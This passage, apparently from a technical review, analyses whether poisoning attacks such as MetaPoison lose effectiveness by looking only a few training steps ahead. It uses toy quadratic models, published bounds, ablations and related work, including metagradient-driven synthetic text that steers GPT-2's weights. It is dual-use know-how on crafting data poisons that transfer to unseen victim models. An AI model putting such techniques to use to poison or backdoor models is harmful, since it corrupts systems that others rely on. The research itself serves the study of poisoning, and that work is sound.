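Training pulls the sharp weight back by a tenth of its displacement at every step. The displacement reaches half its final size after seven steps and soon stops growing, because the pull cancels each new push. In the flat direction, training exerts almost no pull, so the pushes accumulate, but the displacement takes about 6,900 steps to reach half its final size and has barely begun to grow after two.

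The next table shows the value of each direction at several horizons, and how much the best poison for each horizon lowers the adversarial loss after all 80,000 steps.

| Steps ahead | Sharp direction | Flat direction | Final effect of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| 80,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

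Looking 100 steps ahead instead of two improves the final result by only 1%. An attacker who compared short horizons in this model could easily conclude that the horizon doesn't matter.

The result doesn't require a constant learning rate. With the two tenfold cuts that Huang and colleagues give their victims, the flat direction is still worth 0.985 at the end, and the best poison has an effect of 1.40. The result does depend heavily on the attacker's gradient in the flat direction. If that gradient were 0.01 instead of 0.001, the two-step poison would have an effect of 1.1 and the best poison 10.0. If it were 0.00001, the two effects would be practically equal. The example shows how a short horizon can mislead an attacker, but the 29% doesn't measure how much real attacks lose.

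The problem nearly disappears when the curvatures are equal. If both directions had curvature 1, the two-step look-ahead would value each at 19% of its full-run worth. The estimate would be too small, but its direction, and therefore the choice of $u$, would be right. Such an error would hardly affect MetaPoison, because it updates the poisons with Adam, which largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. The harm comes from uneven curvature. In learning-rate tuning, by contrast, *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) found short-horizon bias on a quadratic only when training was noisy as well.

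### Why staggered starting points don't help here

MetaPoison averages look-aheads from many stages of training, but in the quadratic example this does not make up for the short horizon. The curvature, the push and the attacker's gradient are the same everywhere, so a look-ahead from any of the 80,000 steps gives 0.19 for the sharp direction and 0.0002 for the flat one. Averaging over all of them would produce the same poison as using one.

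This may seem odd, since the final adversarial loss is the initial loss plus all the changes along the way. A poison that lowers the loss as much as possible at each step ought to give the lowest total. Schioppa and colleagues find the flaw in this reasoning in their analysis of TracIn, a method that estimates a training example's influence by adding up gradient products over the course of training. Changing an example at one step also changes the weights at which every later step begins. In the notation used here, their corrected formula is

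$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha H_{t-1}\, \delta_{t-1}.$$

TracIn includes only the pushes in the first sum. The second sum is what training does to the displacement already there. In the example, the pushes add up to $8{,}000u$ in both directions, and training removes $7{,}999u$ in the sharp direction but only about $7{,}000u$ in the flat one. An attacker who adds up one-step effects therefore values the sharp direction at 8,000 and the flat one at 8, although the true value of each is 1. In the sharp direction, the attacker counts new pushes as gains when they only replace what training has just removed.

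Truncating the backward pass produces the same error in this example. With a constant learning rate, the last two terms of the full sum also come to 0.19 and 0.0002. The two kinds of truncation agree because the adversarial gradient is constant and earlier displacement doesn't alter later pushes, so the example shows the effect of the missing propagation alone. In a real network, the other omissions could make the result better or worse.

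### Evidence from predicting the effect of training data

Research on data attribution, which estimates how individual training examples affect a model, offers some evidence that curvature and the length of training matter in real networks. Bae and colleagues simplify the full sum by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and gradients as constant within each. This gives the same formula within a segment as in the example. When the number of steps $n$ is small, each direction gets a weight of about $\alpha n$, whatever its curvature $h$. When $n$ is large, the weight approaches $1/h$, so flat directions count for more than sharply curved ones.

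At a learning rate of 0.1, two steps give a weight of about 0.2 to every direction with a curvature well below 5, so a two-step look-ahead is close to a plain dot product of gradients. Influence functions use the long-run weight, $1/h$. They are a classical method for estimating how the optimal parameters would shift if a training example counted for less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate the unrolled gradient when training is long enough.

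The formula therefore predicts that gradient products work better for short training runs and influence functions for long ones. Bae and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction. They removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the models, and checked how well each method had predicted the changes. Influence functions did better than TracIn on models trained close to convergence, but worse on two tasks where the models trained for only three epochs. The segmented method, which accounts for the length of training, did best in both three-epoch tests and in nearly all of the others.

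They also tested Hydra, a method that follows the training run but sets the curvature to zero, so each change to the weights carries through later steps unchanged. They concluded from the comparison that estimating curvature accurately is important. These results make it plausible that ignoring propagation also hurts poisoning attacks, but the evidence is indirect. Removing whole examples differs from adjusting their pixels, and a gradient that predicts poorly across a whole dataset may still be good enough to change the predicted label of one target.

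### What the example leaves out

The two-direction model has no noise. Real batches are random, so a poison's pushes come irregularly, and the clean images in each batch add disturbances. On a quadratic loss, disturbances that don't depend on the poison leave its average effect unchanged, but they make the results of individual runs vary. This variation matters because a targeted attack succeeds only if the target's label changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show in a small regression problem that removing one training point can sharply increase the spread of a model's predictions while shifting their average only modestly. A poison could similarly change an attack's success rate in ways that can't be seen in its average effect.

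The curvature in the example is also constant, whereas in real networks it changes. Bae and colleagues usually got better predictions by dividing training into several segments than by treating it as one. Curvature can also be negative, which makes a push grow. In Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet experiments, the most negative curvature was about −5, and at a learning rate of 0.1 a displacement in such a direction would grow by half in a single step. They also found that the total effect of a changed training example grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, whereas in the quadratic example it levels off. A short look-ahead may therefore undervalue some early pushes as well as overvalue pushes that fade.

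The third simplification is that the attacker and the victim share the same two directions. Real networks start from different random weights, so a direction that is flat for the surrogate may be sharp for the victim or affect the target differently. The best poison's extra effect in the example comes entirely from the flat direction, so an attacker would lose some or all of it if that direction did not behave the same way in the victim. Pixel limits could also reduce the extra effect. The example lets the attacker push equally hard in any direction, but small changes to real images may move some weights much more easily than others.

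## Does theory support a gradient taken through only a few steps?

Huang and colleagues chose $K = 2$ partly because it needed little compute, but they also argued that two steps are enough for a good gradient. They claimed that the error of a truncated gradient shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows, that long unrolls accumulate numerical error, and that an exact gradient for one network overfits to that network. For each claim they cited an earlier paper on tuning training settings or on meta-learning. In those fields, the person optimising also controls the training run, whereas a poisoner does not control the victim's.

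### The exponential error bound

The exponential claim comes from a proposition that Shaban and colleagues proved about the truncated backward pass. Let $g$ be the full gradient and $g_K$ the sum of its last $K$ terms. The proposition assumes plain gradient descent on a twice-differentiable training loss whose curvature never exceeds $h_{\max}$ in size, with a learning rate $\alpha$ of at most $1/h_{\max}$. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the weights of the last $K$ steps, with curvature of at least $h_{\min} > 0$. Then

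$$\|g_K - g\| \;\le\; 2^{\,T-K+1}\,(1-\alpha h_{\min})^K \, M_B \, \|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)\|,$$

where $M_B$ is the size of the largest immediate effect $B_t$ among the omitted steps. If the curvature is at least $h_{\min}$ everywhere, and not only near the end of training, the bound becomes

$$\|g_K - g\| \;\le\; \frac{(1-\alpha h_{\min})^K}{\alpha h_{\min}} \, M_B \, \|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)\|.$$

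Both bounds contain $(1-\alpha h_{\min})^K$ because every omitted push passes through the last $K$ steps, each of which multiplies it by at most $1-\alpha h_{\min}$. The bounds differ in how they treat the earlier steps. If the curvature is positive everywhere, those steps shrink the pushes too, and summing the series gives $1/(\alpha h_{\min})$. Otherwise, the proof covers the worst case, a curvature of $-h_{\max}$, where one step can double a push and repeated doubling gives the factor $2^{T-K+1}$.

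The training loss of a deep network isn't convex, so only the bound with the doubling factor could apply to MetaPoison's victims. For $T = 80{,}000$ and $K = 2$, that factor has more than 24,000 digits. Even if each of the last $K$ steps halved every displacement, $K$ would have to exceed 40,000 to cancel the doubling. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect a small error, though the true error may be far smaller than the bound because real training doesn't double displacements at every step.

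The convex bound is much tighter, but it falls slowly if any direction is nearly flat. In the two-direction example, where the learning rate is 0.1 and the smallest curvature is 0.001, each extra step multiplies the bound by 0.9999. Two steps lower it by 0.02%, and lowering it to 1% of its starting value takes about 46,000 steps, more than half of the victim's run. An error this large can occur, since a two-step backward pass in the example recovers only about 0.02% of the flat direction's value.

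These figures assume a constant learning rate, but the cuts in the victim's learning rate slow the shrinking further. The rate is 0.001 over the last 20,000 steps, and in a direction with a curvature of 0.001, those steps together shrink a displacement by only 2%.

An attacker can use an inaccurate gradient if it still points roughly downhill. Shaban and colleagues also show that if the error is bounded, repeated updates settle near a point where the full gradient is about as small as the error. Under stronger conditions, they show that even a one-step gradient always points downhill, and the updates converge to a point where the full gradient is zero. One of these conditions is that the outer loss must not depend directly on the optimised values in a way that interferes with their effect through training. Poisons satisfy it because they affect the adversarial loss only through the weights.

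MetaPoison does not meet two other conditions. The first is that the problem must be deterministic, but the victim's batches and starting weights are random. The second is that the optimised values must be able to move the weights in every direction near the end of training. A typical batch contains one or two poisons, and their few thousand pixel values cannot move hundreds of thousands of weights independently.

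### What truncated gradients did in practice

Truncation did better in Shaban and colleagues' experiments than these calculations suggest. In the experiment closest to poisoning, they trained a linear classifier on 5,000 handwritten digits, half with corrupted labels, and optimised a weight for each digit so that the classifier would do well on clean validation data. Training took 100 steps. Differentiating through only the last step gave a test accuracy of 87.5%, the last five gave 88.1%, and all 100 gave 88.3%. The truncated gradients didn't lead to points where the full gradient was zero, and this discrepancy shrank only slowly as $K$ increased, but accuracy was only slightly lower.

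However, the setting suited truncation. The researchers had added a penalty on large weights, which makes the loss strongly convex. Every step also used the whole training set, so the last step included the effect of all 5,000 digits. In contrast, the last two batches of a MetaPoison victim's training run contain two or three of the 500 poisons.

They also trained a deep network on one-shot classification, where it must learn to tell handwritten characters apart from one example of each. The gradient's error fell exponentially with $K$ only when a penalty kept the weights near a central value. MetaPoison's standard experiments use no weight decay, the usual penalty of this kind. Adding it would tighten the bound only slightly, since a common setting contributes a curvature of just 0.0005. If that were the smallest curvature, the convex bound would take about 92,000 steps at a learning rate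 of 0.1 to fall to 1%.

More basically, the proposition concerns the last steps of a finished run, whereas MetaPoison looks ahead from partly trained surrogates. Huang and colleagues conclude that "most of the gradient can be well approximated within the first steps", but the first steps of a backward pass are the last steps of training. Under the proposition's assumptions, early training steps contribute little to the gradient because later training erases their effect. MetaPoison computes its gradients from surrogates in about the first 24 epochs, so the same reasoning would count against its choice of steps.

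MetaPoison's two-step gradient is exact for a training run that ends after two steps. Its error comes from substituting that short run for the real one, which the proposition doesn't cover. Shaban and colleagues tested something similar in the one-shot task. They compared a 50-step training run, differentiated through its last step, with a run that stopped after one step. After 15,000 updates to the settings, the 50-step version reached 97.7% accuracy and the one-step version 96.6%.

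Each update took about 0.4 seconds with the 50-step run and 0.1 seconds with the one-step run. The 50-step version reached 95.6% after 5,000 updates, which took about 2,000 seconds, while the one-step version reached its 96.6% in only about 1,500 seconds. So although the 50-step version was better for the same number of updates, the one-step version was better for the same computing time, at least early on.

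### Do long unrolls become unstable?

Huang and colleagues cite Maclaurin and colleagues for the claim that numerical error grows with every unrolled step, even on convex problems. They infer that the later steps of a long unroll may distort the gradient.

The claim fits Maclaurin and colleagues' method of running training backwards. On a convex loss, a training step shrinks small differences in the weights, so reversing the step magnifies them, along with any rounding error. If each training step shrinks a difference by a tenth, reversing roughly 150 steps would increase a rounding error of one ten-millionth to about 1.

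Differentiation alone doesn't cause this problem. If the program stores the weights, or recomputes them from checkpoints, the backward pass multiplies by the same matrices $A_t$ that shrink displacements during training, so on a convex loss with a suitable learning rate, rounding errors fade as the calculation moves back through the run. The convex case is therefore a reason to avoid careless reconstruction of the weights rather than long horizons.

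Where a non-convex loss has negative curvature, $A_t$ magnifies displacements, and a product of thousands of such matrices can be enormous. Even if the program computes the resulting gradient correctly, the attacker may be unable to use it, because the final loss changes so abruptly that its slope at one point doesn't predict the effect of even a small pixel change. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (Vuorio, Beck and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Metz and colleagues (2019) showing that objectives defined over many training steps change abruptly in this way.

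Truncation limits the magnification, since a two-step look-ahead multiplies a perturbation by only one matrix. But truncation also discards the effect of later training, whether or not that effect is erratic. Engstrom and colleagues instead adjusted the training procedure so that the final model responds more smoothly to changes in its training data.

### Does an exact gradient overfit?

The remaining argument is that poisons must work on networks the attacker has never seen. Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Franceschi and colleagues on bilevel programming, which they say shows that exact solutions can overfit the outer objective and that a small $K$ discourages this.

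When someone tunes training settings, the outer objective is usually the loss on a limited set of validation examples. Overfitting that objective means choosing settings that suit those examples but not new ones. A targeted poisoner knows the target image in advance and only needs to change the prediction for that image. The poisons must instead generalise across the victim's starting weights and batch order, so the earlier result is at best an analogy.

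Huang and colleagues gave the NeurIPS referees of MetaPoison more direct evidence. One referee had asked for a comparison with the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues, so Huang's team replicated that attack in a setting like the original one, with 1,000 training examples, flipped labels and no limit on pixel changes. With 5% poisons, the attack caused 6% more error than label flipping alone when the victim started from the same weights as the surrogate, but no more error than label flipping when the victim started from other weights.

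The replication shows that poisons optimised through a whole run can fail to transfer, but it can't show that the long horizon was the cause, because the attack also used a single surrogate, never restarted it, and trained it without random batches. Huang and colleagues' ablation points to the single surrogate, since MetaPoison is also ineffective with one surrogate, even at $K = 2$. If a short horizon were a strong regulariser, those $K = 2$ poisons should have transferred.

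| | One surrogate | Many surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step look-ahead | Ineffective on new victims | 40–90% success with a 1% budget |
| Whole training run | Effective only on victims with the same starting weights | Not tested |

The rows describe different attacks, one targeted and the other indiscriminate, so only comparisons within a row are fair. In the top row, adding surrogates solved the transfer problem without changing the horizon. An attacker could also average whole-run gradients over many surrogates. The computing resources required were a good practical reason not to try this in 2020, but that reason is separate from overfitting.

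### What the referees made of it

Another referee of Huang and colleagues' paper was puzzled that MetaPoison did worse with more unrolled steps, when the approximation should in theory improve. The team replied that this was a misreading, as their ablation had found little difference from two steps upwards. But that finding also weakens the case for a small $K$ as a regulariser. If longer look-aheads caused overfitting, success should have fallen as $K$ rose over at least part of the range they tried.

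The referee who had asked for the comparison also doubted that MetaPoison was a sound approximation to the bilevel problem, and listed other methods that have convergence proofs. After the reply, this referee raised the paper's score to 6 and accepted that the poisons seemed to generalise better than an exact solution would, but still wanted the method "further" motivated and justified. The referee who had raised the puzzle barely changed their assessment, and described the method's impact as "more practical than fundamental".

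The exchange with the referees improved the paper. The final version explains the choice of $K$ at greater length and adds results for indiscriminate attacks and for restarting the surrogates. The team told the referees in its reply that an ensemble with fixed starting weights was not enough for success, but in the published ablation such an ensemble succeeded in about half of the runs.

### Short-horizon bias in learning-rate tuning

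Wu and colleagues coined the term "short-horizon bias" for a failure in automatic learning-rate tuning. Tuning methods of this kind adjust the learning rate to lower the loss a few steps or a few hundred steps ahead, in the hope that the result will also suit a much longer run. To find out why it often doesn't, they studied a model in which training descends a noisy quadratic:

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - c_i)^2.$$

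Each direction $i$ has a fixed curvature $h_i$. The apparent minimum $c_i$ changes at random at every step, as it would with random batches, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ around a true minimum at zero. Without momentum, one step changes the expected squared distance from the minimum as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_i^2] \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha h_i)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_i^2] + (\alpha h_i \sigma_i)^2.$$

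The first term is the distance left after the step, and the second is the jitter that noise adds. A larger learning rate, up to $1/h_i$, removes more of the distance but adds more jitter.

If there is only one direction, the best learning rate for the next step is

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]}{h\,(\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] + \sigma^2)}.$$

In one direction with curvature $h$, the best learning rate starts near $1/h$ when the weights are far from the minimum, and falls as noise becomes the larger part of the error. Choosing the best rate for each step separately is also best over any longer horizon, because a smaller expected squared distance from the minimum now can only lead to a smaller one later. The same holds with many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise, because the total squared distance is then enough to choose the learning rate.

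Greedy choices are also optimal when there is no noise, even if the curvatures differ, provided that the tuner sets momentum as well. Wu and colleagues cite Martens and Grosse (2015), who observed that the greedy choices then reproduce conjugate gradient, a classical optimisation method. On a quadratic, conjugate gradient reaches the lowest loss available to any gradient-based method at every step, so the best choices don't depend on when training stops.

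Short-horizon bias arises when the problem has both noise and unequal curvature. Much of the loss then comes from the weights jittering in the sharp directions, and cutting the learning rate removes this part almost at once. But a small learning rate nearly halts progress in the flat directions, where the weights still have far to go. Tuning the learning rate over a short horizon captures the immediate drop in loss but misses most of the later harm from slower progress.

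Wu and colleagues measured short-horizon bias in a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions over a run of 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended with an expected loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed learning rate and momentum. A schedule optimised for the whole run reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss in the sharp directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate.

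They found the same pattern in neural networks. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, they tuned the initial learning rate and how fast it decayed, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The best decay exponent differed by a factor of more than 100 between the shortest and longest horizons. After 20,000 steps, training loss was more than a thousand times as high with the schedule tuned over 100 steps as with the one tuned over 20,000. Classification error differed less, though the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

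In another experiment, the tuner adjusted the learning rate and momentum during training by looking five steps ahead. On both the digits and CIFAR-10, it soon cut the learning rate to very small values, whatever the starting rate. Using the same batch for all five steps removed the noise from the look-ahead, but the learning rates then became so large that training was unstable. A tuner therefore can't avoid the bias by leaving noise out of its look-ahead when the real training is noisy.

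### What carries over to poisons

The bias in Wu and colleagues' quadratic requires noise, but in the two-direction poisoning example a short horizon misdirects the poison even without noise. The examples differ because a learning-rate tuner can set a new value at every step, and its objective is the same loss that training is already lowering. A poisoner has to fix the poisons before training begins, keep their visible changes within a limit, and rely on displacements that training may undo.

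Unequal curvature alone is therefore enough to misdirect a poison, though this conclusion rests on the poisoning example, and Wu and colleagues did not draw it.

Both kinds of short-sighted optimiser neglect flat directions, but the remedies differ. Wu and colleagues suggest reducing noise, for example with larger batches, or using an optimiser that evens out the curvature. Only the second would correct the bias in the poisoning example, and the attacker can't apply it because the victim chooses the optimiser.

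Their numbers can't be used to estimate how much a poisoner loses by looking only a few steps ahead. A learning rate that is far too small slows all of training, but a misdirected poison can still have much of its intended effect, as the two-step poison does in the example.

### Bias, variance and the number of updates

A biased gradient can still be better if the unbiased one is very noisy. A poison's effect depends on the victim's starting weights and batch order, so a gradient through one surrogate's run is a noisy estimate of the average effect over possible victims. Averaging over more surrogates reduces this noise but can't remove an error that all the gradients share.

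Vuorio and colleagues measured this trade-off in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. They tuned two learning rates, one for early training and one for late training, for an agent that repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs. They differentiated through randomly placed windows of different lengths and compared the results with an accurate numerical estimate of the true gradient. Longer windows generally reduced the bias, though not always steadily, and sharply increased the variance. The variance of the unbiased gradient, taken through all 79 steps, was several orders of magnitude larger than that of the simplest one-step gradient.

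Part of that gap doesn't apply to poisoning. It arises because an agent's behaviour determines the data it will learn from, and correcting the gradient for this adds a great deal of variance. The one-step gradients were also about a tenth as large as the true gradient, which makes their variance look small. But the general trade-off could well apply to poisoning, and it justifies MetaPoison's design better than the exponential bound does. When computing power is limited, 24 noisy look-aheads that each need little compute may be more useful than one exact gradient from a single run.

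Vuorio and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient without a backward pass by making random changes and rerunning training. The variance of these estimates grows more slowly with the length of the run, but the method needs more samples as the number of adjustable values grows. That would be a serious problem for an attacker with 1.5 million pixel values to set.

Accurate gradients also take longer to compute, which leaves time for fewer updates. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) compared gradients through five steps with gradients through whole runs, using each to tune the learning rate, momentum and weight decay of small networks from many random starting values. The short-horizon method adjusted these settings every ten steps during a single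 run, while the full-horizon method restarted training after each adjustment. The table gives the average test loss, where lower is better, with the number of adjustments in brackets.

| Dataset | Training steps | Five-step gradient | Full-run gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Energy | 200 | 30 (20) | 14 (30) |
| UCI Power | 200 | 100 (20) | 49 (30) |
| Kin8nm (loss × 1,000) | 200 | 52 (20) | 32 (30) |
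| Fashion-MNIST | 1,000 | 0.45 (100) | 0.45 (50) |
| UCI Energy | 4,000 | 0.93 (400) | 5.2 (30) |

A full horizon clearly helped on the three small regression datasets when training lasted 200 steps, but it made practically no difference on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the Fashion-MNIST loss surface is complicated enough for the tuner to get stuck in similar local optima at any horizon. On a longer Fashion-MNIST run, they extended the window from five steps to 200 and made 50 adjustments instead of 1,000 to keep the amount of computation the same. The result was slightly worse.

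In the 4,000-step run on UCI Energy, the full-horizon method did much worse than the short-horizon method, although it used about 30 times as many training steps. It made only 30 adjustments, while the short-horizon method made 400. The number of adjustments differs in every row of the table, so the results can't separate the benefit of a longer horizon from the benefit of more adjustments. Clarke and colleagues reasonably treat short-horizon bias as one factor among several when choosing a method.

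The number of updates matters for poisons too. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, poisoned frog images made up 10% of the training data and the target was an aeroplane. The adversarial loss after two look-ahead steps stopped improving after about 25 rounds of crafting, but when the researchers trained new victims on poisons saved at different rounds, the poisons kept getting more effective for up to 200 rounds. The two-step loss was a poor guide to the final effect, and an attacker with only enough compute for a few dozen whole-run gradients might have stopped too early.

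## What happens when the number of unrolled steps is varied?

If short look-aheads mislead attackers, poisons should improve when the attacker looks further ahead. Huang and colleagues tested this by crafting poisons with different values of $K$ and measuring how often each set succeeded. A single step gave clearly worse poisons. Success hardly changed between two steps and nine, and was slightly higher at twelve. They recommended two steps because this works well and needs little computation. By their counting method, two steps take 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, while twelve would take 34,560.

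Twelve steps are 3% of one epoch and 0.015% of the victim's run, so the experiment compares very short horizons with each other. It can't show what unrolling 1,000 or 10,000 steps would do.

Small differences are also hard to detect because success varies widely between targets. When Geiping and colleagues ran MetaPoison on ten random target images with eight victims each, the average success rate had a standard error of about 8 percentage points. In an experiment of that size, the slight rise at twelve steps could easily be due to chance.

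Changing $K$ changes the number of poisons in the look-ahead as well as its length. With 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, a two-step look-ahead contains 2.5 poisons on average and a twelve-step one contains 15, so the longer version captures more of how poisons act together. Both versions still start from surrogates that have trained only on clean data, and for at most about 24 epochs. Raising $K$ to twelve does almost nothing to address either limitation.

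### A plateau can hide a large bias

In the earlier example with one sharp and one flat direction, looking twelve steps ahead instead of one improves the final result by less than 0.1%. The example therefore fits the plateau but not the poor result at $K = 1$. Adding a third, very sharp direction accounts for both.

Suppose this direction has a curvature of 10, and the attacker's gradient in it is 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies a displacement in this direction by $1 - 0.1 \times 10 = 0$. Only the latest push remains, so a steady push lowers the final adversarial loss by just 0.1. An attacker has to look two steps ahead to see a push disappear, so one who looks only one step ahead values the very sharp direction as highly as the sharp one.

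| Steps ahead | Very sharp direction | Sharp direction | Flat direction | Final effect of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.0002 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.0009 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.0012 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.095 | 1.09 |
| 80,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.42 |

The final effect jumps by a fifth between one step and two, then rises slowly until it almost levels off. Huang's team found roughly this pattern. In this example, the twelve-step poison is still 29% weaker than the best one. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that real networks lose this much, but they show that a plateau between two and twelve steps is compatible with a large bias.

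### The two-step loss gets the size of the effect wrong

MetaPoison's crafting curves give more direct evidence that a two-step look-ahead is a poor measure of how well poisons work. In the frog-and-aeroplane experiment described earlier, the two-step loss stopped improving after about 25 rounds, while the poisons kept getting more effective for up to 200. The loss fell from about 9 to about 4 but never reached zero, so, taken at face value, it predicts that the attack will fail.

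The attack still worked on fully trained victims. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the poisons nudging the model slightly at each step, with the nudges building up over training.

But these nudges can't simply add up. If every two steps lowered the loss by 5, the victim's 80,000 steps would lower it by 200,000. In a separate experiment, the team trained 72 victims at each of three poison levels, using poisoned dog images and a bird image as the target. The adversarial loss ended at around 12 without poisons and around −6 with a 5% poison budget, a difference of 18. The two experiments used different targets and budgets, but that can hardly explain a 10,000-fold gap. Either later training must undo nearly all of the nudges, or the nudges must shrink as the victim learns to fit the poisons.

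### A wrong size need not mean a wrong direction

As the case of equal curvatures showed, an attacker can still make good poisons with a gradient of the wrong size, provided that its direction is right. Let $g$ be the true gradient, $\tilde g$ the attacker's estimate and $\varphi$ the angle between them. A small step of size $\beta$ against $\tilde g$ changes the true adversarial loss by about

$$-\beta\, g \cdot \tilde g = -\beta\, \|g\|\, \|\tilde g\| \cos\varphi.$$

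The loss falls as long as the angle is below 90 degrees, and for a step of fixed length it falls in proportion to $\cos\varphi$. In the two-direction example the angle is 45 degrees, whose cosine is 0.71, so the loss falls 29% less than it would at an angle of zero.

The crafting curves suggest that the angle in MetaPoison was usually below 90 degrees, because the poisons kept getting more effective after round 25, while the two-step gradient was still the only thing guiding changes to them. But the curves don't show whether the angle was 10 degrees or 80, since the attack makes progress at either angle, though much more slowly at 80.

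MetaPoison's standard attack stops after 60 rounds, but the poisons in this experiment were still improving at 200. Its reported success rates may therefore understate what a two-step gradient can achieve with more rounds.

### Comparing 1, 8 and 96 steps with synthetic text

In their work on metagradients as rewards, Thrush and colleagues compared short horizons with a complete training run. They had a language model, the generator, paraphrase Wikipedia articles and trained GPT-2 on the paraphrases. The reward for each paraphrase measured how GPT-2's final score would change if that paraphrase counted slightly more in training.

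One goal was to draw the number 67 in GPT-2's weights. The researchers treated a patch of 42 weights in the output layer as pixels, each coloured by whether training raised or lowered that weight. Another goal was to shrink the output layer's weights overall. For both goals, they computed rewards by training GPT-2 for 1, 8 or 96 steps and differentiating through all of them. They always tested the generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps on paraphrases of new articles, so only the 96-step rewards covered the full length of the test. The 1-step and 8-step rewards covered shorter runs from the same starting weights.

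The researchers describe the correlation between more unrolled steps and better test results as weak, although longer horizons generally made the results steadier. In the weight-shrinking task, the one-step version stopped improving early. Only the 96-step version with Adam drew all 42 pixels correctly. Its first run came close, and it succeeded after the team retrained the generator on a different sample of articles. Because only this version got a second try, its success is weak evidence that the others couldn't have succeeded.

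The design also put the long horizon at a disadvantage. To give each version the same number of paraphrases, the researchers updated the generator 3,840 times with the one-step reward, 480 times with the eight-step reward and only 40 times with the 96-step reward. Each of the 40 updates used 96 times as many paraphrases as a one-step update, which reduces noise, but the 96-step version still did best with about 1% as many updates as the one-step version. In the learning-rate experiments, by contrast, the full-horizon method sometimes lost badly when it made fewer updates.

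The choice of optimiser mattered more than the horizon. Plain gradient descent failed on both tasks at every horizon, even though the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates for it and hadn't needed to tune Adam's.

One unrolled step was enough for some goals. In another experiment, Thrush and colleagues rewarded the generator for improving a small Llama model's predictions of text in German, Spanish, French or Italian, using metagradients through one training step. With the Adam optimizer, the generator learned to write in the right language, although its instructions never mentioned translation. The team then trained Llama on 10 million tokens (word pieces) of this text, or about 150 steps at their batch size. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 204 to 31 on the Spanish test.

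A generator trained with gradient descent also lowered Spanish perplexity, to 54, with text that wasn't in Spanish. So the optimiser mattered less here than in the weight-drawing task. The horizon probably mattered less too, because Spanish text that helps a model at the first step is likely to keep helping at the hundredth. Later steps can more easily undo a pattern in particular weights.

These experiments differ from MetaPoison in ways that make the attacker's job easier. The generator wrote all the training text, not 1% of it. In the GPT-2 experiments, training always started from the same public weights, so the attacker knew the initialisation. The run was only 96 steps long. The researchers wanted to steer a model's weights and outputs. They did not test any defence, though they warn that attackers could use the method for poisoning.

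### Gradient matching succeeds with a one-step horizon

The success of gradient matching, which in effect looks one step ahead, is the strongest evidence that targeted poisoning doesn't need a long horizon. In Geiping and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-18, described earlier, gradient matching succeeded more than twice as often as MetaPoison. The victim models trained for 40 epochs, or about 15,600 steps, with three learning rate cuts.

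To see why this could work, the researchers trained one clean and one poisoned ResNet-18 and measured the average cosine similarity between the victim's training gradient and the adversarial gradient in every epoch. The similarity was negative through most of training for the clean model but stayed positive throughout for the poisoned one, so ordinary training kept pushing the target towards the wrong label. The attacker had optimised the alignment at a single set of weights, but it carried over to the weights the victim passed through.

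This success seems to conflict with MetaPoison's poor result at $K = 1$. If a one-step horizon were enough to ruin an attack, gradient matching should fail too. Its designers' ablations point to other differences that could matter:

| Version of gradient matching | Average success |
|---|---|
| Standard, with 250 updates to the poisons | 91% |
| 50 updates | 40% |
| Matching the gradients' lengths as well as their directions | 61% |

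With 50 updates, gradient matching did about as well as MetaPoison does with its usual 60. An update doesn't mean the same thing in the two attacks, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But together with MetaPoison's crafting curves, the result suggests that part of the gap between the attacks comes from how long the attacker optimises rather than how far ahead they look.

The third row matters because a one-step look-ahead favours poisons with large gradients, and those gradients may shrink as the victim trains. Ignoring the length of the gradients may remove some of the harm from a short horizon without unrolling more steps.

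The surrogate's stage of training can also matter. Geiping's team varied how long the surrogate trained before they computed its gradients. Training for 20 epochs could be enough when each pixel could change by up to 16. With a limit of 8, which makes the attack harder, longer training increased the success rate. MetaPoison also has a limit of 8 but uses only surrogates from early in training.

None of this measures the effect of the horizon. Geiping's team tested two feature-collision objectives in their own framework, with the same surrogate and simulated data augmentation, and these succeeded less than 4% of the time on ResNet-18. However, they ran MetaPoison as a complete, separate attack, so its two-step objective was not tested in that framework. The comparison shows that a good one-step attack can beat a two-step attack with a different design, but leaves open whether gradient matching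 would gain from more steps.

The attack also already succeeded 90% of the time, which left little room for such a gain. A test of longer horizons would be more informative on a stricter benchmark with a pixel limit of 8 and 100 fixed scenarios. On that benchmark, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18 with one surrogate and 55% with four.

### Longer windows in dataset distillation

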